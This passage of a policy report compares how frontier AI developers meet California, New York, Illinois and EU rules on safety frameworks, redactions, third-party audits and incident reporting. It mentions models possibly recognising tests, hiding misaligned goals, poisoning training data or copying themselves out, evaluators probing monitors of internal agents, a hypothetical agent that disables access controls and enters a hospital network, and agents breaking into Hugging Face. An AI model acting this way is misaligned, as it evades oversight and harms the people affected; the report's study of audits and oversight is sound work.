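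A company with a single framework has only one set of definitions to maintain. Adding a separate voluntary policy gives it a place for ambitious or experimental commitments, where breaking one is less likely to bring a fine, but it should then publish a table matching the two frameworks' terms and thresholds. OpenAI's tiers and levels would be easy to match for biology and cybersecurity, but harder for loss of control, because the newer framework measures autonomy and deception while the older one measures how much a model speeds up AI research.

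### What a developer can leave out

According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary, SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They may also redact to comply with federal or state law. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

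Anthropic's grounds for redacting Risk Reports are wider than those in SB 53. They include contracts with third parties and personal privacy, and the policy says the list is not complete. Privacy laws might justify some of these redactions under SB 53, but a confidentiality agreement with a supplier would not be enough by itself. For each detail the company withholds, the evidence file should therefore record the ground separately for each document.

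*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) makes a good case for telling different audiences different amounts. A regulator may need the exact method that defeated a safeguard to judge the repair. Publishing the method would help attackers, and most readers only need to know that it exists and how serious it is. The same reasoning supports a confidential annex on insider threats. But a company can hide embarrassing facts in the same way, and the public can't tell whether it withheld something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

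A shorter version of a report should not support a different conclusion from the full one. Suppose a filter blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but testers then found a method that defeated it every time. If the full report includes both results and the public version includes only the first, readers of the public version would think the filter works. The company could prevent this by adding "Testers also found a reliable way past the filter, which we are withholding for public safety".

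To apply the test, a company could ask a qualified colleague who hasn't seen the full report to read the public version and write down how serious the risk is and why. If the answer differs from the full report's conclusion, the company has removed too much.

Anthropic uses a related test, calling a Risk Report "significantly redacted" if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. This test is stricter in one respect, because a public version that states the right conclusion can still fail if it leaves out the evidence. But a significantly redacted report requires outside review only if it also covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a report is significantly redacted, although at least 200 employees see the unredacted text and could object. An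 outside reviewer, if there is one, comments publicly on whether the redactions were justified and whether they hide anything material to a disagreement.

### When a contradiction becomes a legal problem

SB 53 does not require a company's documents to agree, but if two conflict, at least one may be false or misleading, and California could have both the public report and the confidential summary. The law bans materially false or misleading statements, including those about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and whether a large developer follows its own framework.

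A broken promise can therefore lead to two violations. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before every release and then skips one, it has breached the framework. If it then states in its model report that it followed the framework, that statement may also be unlawful. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect an employee's honest mistake in the report, but it doesn't cover the missed test.

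Separating voluntary documents from legal ones gives a developer only partial protection. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework may not count as breaching OpenAI's SB 53 framework. But a false description of the Preparedness Framework could still mislead readers about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, especially because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks together describe its practices. It is also uncertain how a court would treat borderline cases, because, as Stelling and colleagues note, the law does not make clear what counts as violating a framework.

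An evidence file also creates a legal risk, because it can show that someone knew of a contrary result and published anyway. That seems a reason to resolve contradictions before publication rather than to avoid keeping records.

### Does liability encourage vague promises?

If a company can be fined for breaking a specific promise, its lawyers have a reason to make the promise less specific. They could replace "we will test every model before release", which is easy to breach, with "we may test models as appropriate", which is almost impossible to breach. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would hold developers to their commitments, but a developer can also reduce its risk of being fined by committing to less.

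OpenAI's two frameworks illustrate this worry. The voluntary one contains an instruction to halt development at the Critical level. The one written for regulators has no such instruction in its tiers, and says the company "may solicit" outside expert input. But it also contains firm commitments, such as publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, and a short public summary can be expected to leave things out.

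Liability can't be the whole explanation. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks they scored, and companies wrote nearly all of those frameworks before SB 53 became law. When Anthropic made its policy less binding in February 2026, it said the reason was that pausing alone could let less careful competitors set the pace.

The laws also limit how vague a framework can be. New York will require detail on how a developer handles each subject, and the EU Code requires measurable tiers. A regulator that reads "as appropriate" in a framework can ask who decides, on what evidence and by when.

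Developers can reduce the risk by making firm promises about actions they control and explaining their uncertainty about results. A company can promise to run a named set of tests before release, record any disagreement and publish the outcome within 30 days, but it can't honestly promise that no one will ever get past its safeguards. A company could keep all its promises about procedure and still release a dangerous model, but those promises give outsiders something definite to check, unlike a promise to manage risk "appropriately".

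## Making third-party audits test the same claims

Firm promises in a safety framework help outsiders only if somebody checks that the company kept them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor to check this from 2028, and some companies already use outside reviewers voluntarily. These reviewers have similar names for quite different jobs, so a developer that wants one audit to support its filings in several places first has to decide which claims the auditor will test.

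### Compliance, accuracy and risk

An auditor can answer three questions about a developer:

- *Compliance:* did the company follow its safety framework?
- *Accuracy:* are its published claims true?
- *Risk:* is the remaining danger acceptable?

Suppose a framework lets a company release a model if fewer than 60% of novices complete a laboratory exercise with its help. The company gives 20 novices the model and another 20 only internet access. Ten people in the first group complete the exercise, and two in the second. The company releases the model and writes in its model report that the model gives novices "no meaningful help".

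An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, since the company ran the promised test and the 50% success rate is below the threshold. But the published claim is false, because the model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 50%. The risk could also be unacceptable, since the threshold allows an increase that large.

A company can also fail on compliance alone. If its framework required the test before release and the company ran it the day after, the company broke its framework, even if the model was harmless and everything it published was true.

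An auditor needs different evidence for each question. To check compliance, the auditor mostly needs records of who did what and when. To check accuracy, the auditor needs the raw results and ideally a chance to rerun some tests. On risk, the auditor can judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, but has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### What Illinois requires

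The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text of SB 315, the version that both chambers passed, sets out the audit duty in Section 10.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Start date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later |
| Criteria | The requirements of Section 10 |
| Auditor | A competent third party with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
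| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Security | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises |
| Contents | Compliance, deviations and the reasons for them, recommendations, internal controls, audit staff, conflicts of interest, methods, information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature |
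| Readers | The developer gets the full report; within 30 days the public gets a summary and a redacted copy, and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General get the redacted copy |

Under the Act, these audits assess compliance, although Mondaq's description of them as "examining model risks and mitigations" suggests a verdict on risk. Section 10 covers the framework, model reports, summaries on internal use and redactions, while other sections cover incident reports, registration and whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore find substantial compliance in a year when the company failed to report a critical safety incident.

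The audit also covers accuracy to some extent, because Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can't confirm that a company obeyed this ban without considering whether its main claims are true. But the Act doesn't specify how thoroughly the auditor must check them. If a company claims that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, one auditor might accept the figure while another might test the filter.

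The authorities may never see the full report. They can ask for access, but the Act again lets the developer redact it. Section 10 does not require developers to send the state an unredacted copy. Lawmakers evidently expected the state to receive some, since the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

The first findings may take a while to appear. A developer must retain an auditor each year from 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report. The Illinois framework requirement also takes effect on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who began that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

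### Who audits the auditors

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. A developer may not make the fee depend on the findings, but it can hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so a specialist auditing firm would probably depend heavily on each of them.

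Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms that make it harder for the company to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Illinois Act includes few of these protections, although it requires the auditor to report any conflicts of interest and how it manages them.

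Auditors also lack agreed criteria. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found that standards for assessing frontier AI are still at an early stage. General auditing standards can help an auditor plan the work and choose samples, but not decide whether 20 novices are enough for a biology test. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same company has substantially complied, especially if its framework is vague.

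California's legislators have concentrated on the auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would create a state register where AI auditors enrol and a way for the public to report misconduct. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Neither text requires frontier developers to have an audit. The register would at least show who is doing audits, but the legal defence could increase the pressure on certifiers to be lenient.

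Six companies agreed to an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company could try to use its Illinois auditor for the accord's audit too, but it would have to say whether the auditor had examined anything beyond Section 10.

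### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. At higher levels, an audit would also give an increasingly reliable estimate of the risk from the whole company.

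It would cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, including accidents and loss of control
- information security, such as theft of model weights or user data
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI or encouragement of self-harm

According to the proposal, California's and New York's laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social phenomena. The EU Code fully covers everything except social phenomena, which it covers in part. An audit limited to the Illinois Act, which defines catastrophic risk in the same way as the California and New York laws, would leave similar gaps.

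The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | No glaring problems in one system, relying heavily on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
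| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computation and decisions; interviews across the company | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence from the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Conclusions are highly likely to be true | Very sophisticated deception; compromised monitoring or hardware |
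| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Conclusions hold even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible. The levels also don't simply measure effort, since an auditor might need less access at a company with one small product than at one with dozens of internal models.

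Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 with some investment. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be possible in 2027 with enough research. Several of the authors work for organisations that could expect to do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so the more optimistic dates deserve some caution.

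An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead readers about the company. The proposal calls this an "abstraction error". An auditor might test the best-protected model and miss a riskier one. The company might later change a filter, add a tool, or connect two safe components in an unsafe way. It might protect its public product well but store its model weights insecurely.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. An auditor who tested only the public product could have found the filters working and never learned about the platforms. To catch the gap, the auditor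 would have had to get a list of every way people could reach the model and test a sample of them.

Audit findings can also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues want a conclusion to expire when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. An Illinois audit is due only once a year, and a developer might release several models between audits. The auditor should therefore state the model versions, safeguards and dates behind each conclusion, as the developer would in its evidence file.

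Illinois does not set an assurance level. An auditor could find "substantial compliance" after three weeks of reading documents or after six months of interviews and tests, and the published summaries might look identical. But the Act requires the auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so an informed reader could often estimate the audit's assurance level.

### Compliance reviews, internal audit and embedded assessments

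Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose having an independent outsider assess whether a company is following its framework, much like the Illinois audit. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure both staff and the public, but also to create security risks, add costs and possibly damage the company's reputation. For each practical question, such as who does the review and what to publish, they describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options.

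Such a review can establish whether a company ran its tests before release or whether the right executive approved a decision, but it can't make up for a bad threshold or a vague promise.

Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work and ideally report to the board rather than to the managers they check. They can examine sensitive systems all year and already know how the company works. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and outsiders rarely see what they find.

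An external auditor can use the internal team's work as a starting point. Illinois auditors must assess a company's internal controls in detail, and they will find this easier if an internal team has already recorded which controls failed and what managers did about it. But the external auditor might merely repeat the internal team's conclusions, leaving readers with two opinions based on the same test.

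Embedded assessments give outsiders some of the same advantages. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents comparable to what its employees have, usually while the evaluators work in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

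Charnock and colleagues want developers to go well beyond these pilots. Evaluators would work continuously and cover at least three subjects:

- whether the company's monitoring catches harmful actions by its internal agents
- whether those agents can get round their security controls and permissions
- whether models behave as intended throughout their development and use

The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body.

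The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded assessments. These could considerably improve the evidence on whether companies' claims are accurate, because evaluators can try to defeat a safeguard instead of relying on the company's statement that it works. But they wouldn't automatically meet Illinois's requirements, since evaluators could spend a year attacking a monitoring system without checking whether the company published its model reports on time.

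Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets and that their work takes up staff time. They suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. These measures are reasonable, but a company could also use them to steer evaluators away from a problem, so Charnock and colleagues want companies to give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request for information.

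### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The fullest public record of outsiders checking a developer's risk claims comes from METR's work with Anthropic, which began in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage. According to METR (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. The report and METR's review went through several revisions. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits.

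METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report discusses eight ways the model's own actions could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the full text of the report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions.

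METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements about the evidence. It thought that the model might have recognised it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

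The review also shows how outsiders can check redactions. METR considered what each redaction covered, whether Anthropic's reason was right, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was fair, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found all five redactions reasonable, although Anthropic could have published some information from one. An auditor could use the same method on redacted reports for California or Illinois.

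Anthropic told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model's real performance was probably lower than the published result. METR became slightly less worried about the ability it tested, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed errors. Someone who read only Anthropic's published results would not have learned any of this.

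Much of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate research relied on a survey of 16 employees. The sabotage report stated that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had then changed their answers, but it thought the follow-up might have pressured them. It rated this a minor issue.

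METR examined the same survey again in the spring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's February Risk Report had stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR concluded that this statement was inaccurate and that Anthropic should have reported one missing answer and 15 negative ones.

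The survey's bigger weakness was that its most negative answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 negative answers could not show that the risk was very low.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. The questions therefore had different answers in this case, since a published sentence was wrong and the report's evidence was inadequate, but the conclusion about risk was probably right.

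It also shows a limit of such reviews. In both, METR was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 without major incidents. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it will never exist for a model that is not released.

METR released two versions of each 2026 review. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other takes account of Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review. The corrected version rates the survey information as sufficient, so readers who saw only its ratings could miss the error. Developers often fix problems before an audit report appears, which is good for safety but can make their first drafts look more reliable than they were.

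Anthropic had a general right to veto both reviews, though it let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports. Anthropic redacted nothing from the research review, and METR reworded one minor point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future publication checks to cover only redactions. As long as a company can veto a review, readers can't be sure that a less favorable one would have been published.

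The research review did not cover the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons or the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. METR took a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), making its own assessment of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, this involved more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. The two approaches complement each other because a reviewer who starts from the company's argument can easily miss a danger that the company never thought of.

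Anthropic's reports don't automatically get outside review either. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request it, but thezvi (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### One audit for several regimes

A large developer that has signed the EU Code might hire an auditor in July 2028 to do the audit Illinois requires. It might also want to use the findings to check its California and New York documents, its filings with the EU's AI Office and its promises under the White House accord.

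The auditor first takes as its criteria each requirement in Section 10 of the Illinois Act and each promise in the developer's framework. It then picks 12 important claims from the developer's evidence file and compares how the model report, the confidential summaries and the EU Model Report state each one. The auditor should choose these claims itself, because a company would be tempted to offer its safest ones. For risk, it could use METR's method and rate separately whether the company presents its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound and whether the auditor agrees with the conclusion.

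*Mapping the findings.* The auditor finds three things:

| Finding | Illinois | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company ran every biology test it had promised before its May release | Supports compliance | Supports the company's statement that it followed its framework | Shows that the tests happened, but does not replace testing by outside evaluators |
| The model report claims that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests; it blocked 380 of the 400 that the auditor tried | Possible false statement, unless reasonable and in good faith | The same problem under each state's ban on false statements | The company should correct the Model Report if it repeats the figure |
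| The framework promises human review of every AI-written change to training code; 6 of 200 sampled changes had none | A deviation, which the auditor must explain if it is material | Possible breach of the framework | Possible breach, if the EU framework contains the same promise |

If the filter's true rate were 99%, it would have missed about four of the 400 requests, not 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor would still have to check whether its requests were as difficult as the company's. If they were harder, both figures could be right, and the model report would need to describe the test conditions better.

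The missing reviews are harder to interpret. If the company made 9,000 such changes and the sample was random, 3% implies that about 270 were not reviewed, but the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 600. Whether that is "material" depends on what the changes did, since one unreviewed change to a monitoring system might matter more than 500 spelling corrections.

A yearly audit can't cover everything the EU expects, because it would often come too late to serve as the Code's outside testing of new models. If the developer hired the same firm for both jobs, the firm would be auditing its own tests. It would be better to hire one firm to test the model and another to check whether the testers had enough time and access.

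*Stating what the auditor did not examine.* In this case the list might include:

- models that the company built for individual customers
- contractors' platforms
- manipulation
- incident reports
- whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough

The list should appear in the public summary, next to the conclusions. The auditor could then give three separate verdicts, each with its assurance level. For example, it might find with moderate assurance that the company substantially complied, apart from the missing code reviews. It might also find that 11 of the 12 claims were accurate, and that the evidence supported the company's conclusion about biological risk, while giving no opinion on other risks. A regulator in another state could use the findings relevant to its own questions and ask for more information on the rest. Illinois could instead accept compliance with a federal rule,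 if that rule required comparable audits.

Shared criteria reduce repeated work, but they can spread mistakes. If regulators everywhere accepted a staff survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%", every developer could pass the same uninformative test. The March review of Opus 4.6 shows how easily mistakes spread even without common rules. The claim about the 16 employees appeared in more than one of Anthropic's documents, and an experienced reviewer repeated part of the error before finding it two months later.

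Auditors can reduce this danger by agreeing on what a report must state while varying how they test it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set some of their own measures as well as confirm the company's. They cite security testers, who work through a list but also look for unexpected weaknesses. A developer could reserve perhaps a fifth of the auditor's time for tests that neither it nor any regulator had specified. It could also change auditors every few years, although a new firm would need time to learn how the company works and might miss things the old one would have caught.

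## Reporting one incident to several authorities

One incident can require a developer to notify three states, the EU and investors. The developer has to write these notices quickly, and their deadlines differ in length and starting point. An Illinois audit does not check whether a developer reported its safety incidents, so the developer has to get the notices right without an auditor's help.

### What counts as an incident, and what starts the clock

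The state rows below are based on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York Legislature's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's signed Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the EU deadlines. The last row is a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for public companies, as described in a September 2026 explainer by the news outlet CNA.

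| Regime | Event | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers it | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | The developer determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
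| Illinois (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe it happened | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the danger | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
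| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach | As above | 5 days | As above |
| EU | Death | As above | 10 days | As above |
| EU | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | As above | 15 days | As above |
| SEC | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | The company decides that it is material | 4 business days | The public, through an SEC filing |

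The three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident. Two of the categories, loss of control and tampering with model weights, require a death or "bodily injury", with no minimum severity, so one broken wrist could be enough. A third, harm from a catastrophic risk, has to reach the much higher casualty or damage threshold in the states' definition of that risk. The EU's list is wider and includes serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

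New York's shorter deadline came out of negotiations over the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders secured the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" trigger. California's SB 53 refers only to "discovering" an incident and does not define the word, so a Californian developer could argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation finished.

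The EU's reporting trigger is closer to New York's. A company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. For these models, the AI Act requires only a report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the Code, although *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, attributes them to the Act. A company that has not signed the Code therefore has a vaguer duty.

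The 24-hour notice goes to whoever can deal with the danger, and it could be the only notice a police force or health agency receives. California's and New York's ordinary deadlines are "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which might mean that the urgent notice replaces the ordinary one. Illinois's law has no such phrase. A developer is safest sending both notices in all three states.

The SEC's reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that an incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay. The rule is meant to inform investors, so it may not cover an incident that injures someone but doesn't matter to the share price. It may also cover a costly theft of company secrets that isn't a critical safety incident. Privately held developers don't have to report under this rule.

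CNA also points out that all 50 states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has been exposed in a breach. No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has caused no concrete harm. California's fourth category, deception of the developer, can cover some such behaviour, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

### An incident discovered on a Monday at 09:00

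Suppose a large developer is listed on an American stock exchange and has signed the EU Code. At 09:00 on Monday 7 June 2027, a hospital in Belgium phones to say that the monitors on one ward have been off since 03:00. The developer's logs show that an AI agent built on its released model and running on its servers disabled some of the company's access controls overnight and entered the hospital's network. The agent is still running. A patient was injured during the outage, but nobody knows yet whether the outage caused the injury.

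The case could fit the states' third category, loss of control causing injury. California's and Illinois's laws do not require the harm to happen in the state. New York's applies if anyone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

At 11:00 the engineers stop the agent. Before they restart any servers they should copy the logs, because evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* warns. On Thursday afternoon, the company's executives decide that the breach of its own servers is material to investors. If a "day" means a calendar day, the notices fall due as follows:

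| Due | Recipient | What the notice must cover | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 June, 09:00 | Belgian police or health authority | The danger; the state laws prescribe no contents | Almost everything else |
| Wednesday 9 June | AI Office | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role and the response so far | The root cause, and any facts the company lists as unknown |
| Thursday 10 June, 09:00 | New York's office; both Illinois authorities | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description | The cause and the full extent of the harm |
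| Wednesday 16 June | SEC | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company | Effects not yet determined, if the filing identifies them |
| Tuesday 22 June | California's Office of Emergency Services | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description | The cause and the full extent of the harm |

Each state's form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer reporting to Illinois will have to answer it, even though the state's list of required disclosures doesn't include it.

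The Wednesday deadline applies if the company suspects serious and irreversible disruption of the hospital. If the monitors are working again by Monday afternoon, the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach probably applies instead, and the report is due on Saturday 12 June. If the patient dies, the company must also consider the ten-day limit. A single report on Wednesday would meet all these deadlines, and the company would not have to decide by then which category fits best.

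The state deadlines depend on what the company could reasonably believe on Monday. If, at 15:00 on Wednesday, doctors link the injury to the outage, the company could argue that it had no reasonable belief before then that a qualifying incident had occurred. That would move the New York and Illinois deadlines to Saturday afternoon and California's to 24 June. But the company knew on Monday that its agent was out of control and that a patient had been injured during the outage, so two extra days are not worth the risk of a fine in each state.

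California's deadline comes six days after the SEC's. If the company waits until then, California officials could learn of the incident from the news, because SEC filings are public. The company would do better to send California its New York notice on Thursday, with the headings changed to match California's form.

The company can base all its notices on one statement that separates what it knows from what it suspects. The statement might read, "Our agent entered the hospital's network at about 03:00. A patient suffered an injury during the outage. We do not yet know whether the outage caused it." A writer under pressure might shorten this to "Our agent injured a patient" for one authority, which overstates the evidence, and to "Our agent caused an outage" for another, which omits the injury that may make the incident reportable.

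### Getting a correction to every recipient

On Thursday 17 June the engineers find that the agent first entered the network on Saturday 5 June, two days earlier than they had thought, and that it also reached a second hospital. Every notice the company has sent so far contains a wrong date and an incomplete account of the harm.

| Recipient | How the correction arrives | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
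| California, New York and Illinois | An amended report, sent to both authorities in Illinois | No; a developer "may" file one |
| AI Office | An update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Yes, for signatories of the Code |
| SEC | An amended filing, due within four business days of the company determining the missing information | Yes, for required information missing from the first filing |
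| Belgian authority | By whatever contact the company used on Monday | The state laws set no rule |

If the company sent its first EU report on 9 June, an update would be due by 7 July. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists root cause analysis and corrective actions among the things EU reports should eventually include. So the AI Office would receive a full explanation, while New York might still have only a three-sentence notice with the wrong date. New York's regulator could close this gap, because the RAISE Act lets it consider rules requiring information after an incident.

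Even without such rules, the company would be unwise to leave the old notice uncorrected. It might repeat the wrong date in its next risk summary, and by then it could hardly claim that the statement was reasonable.

The state authorities may also have shared the first notice with other parts of government, and the laws do not require them to tell the developer that they have done so or to forward an amendment. The company should therefore start the correction with the date of the notice it replaces, list what has changed and ask each authority to send it to anyone who received the original. The evidence file is the natural place to record who received which version. The Future of Life Institute gives a minimum of five years for keeping EU incident reports.

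New York and Illinois require large developers to name three contacts when they register. These contacts should receive every version of the incident report, since officials with questions will probably call them first.

### Why one form can't do three jobs

Besides these notices, the company has to help the hospital and may want to warn other developers. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a brief on how these tasks differ. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one:

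| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and recovering |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

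In the hospital case, response means stopping the agent and telling the hospital which machines it reached. The hospital needs that information within minutes, and much of it will be too technical for a regulator's form. Reporting means sending the notices in the timeline. Sharing means telling other developers which weakness in the access controls the agent exploited, so they can check their own controls.

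A single form would not work for both authorities and other developers. Engineers need enough detail to fix the problem, but that detail could help an attacker and would take too long to write up for a 72-hour deadline. Sharing with other developers is also voluntary, and the Forum expects companies to share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report or expose them to penalties.

The Forum's members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and members may use the shared information only for safety and security. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete security improvements, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

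It also recommends narrow definitions of reportable incidents and prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Broad definitions can make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and a voluntary channel lets them choose which near misses to disclose. The hospital is not a member, so it would learn nothing through this channel, and the state laws do not require the developer to tell it either.

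### Two breaches in 2026

The party that suffers an attack may discover it first. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage give this sequence:

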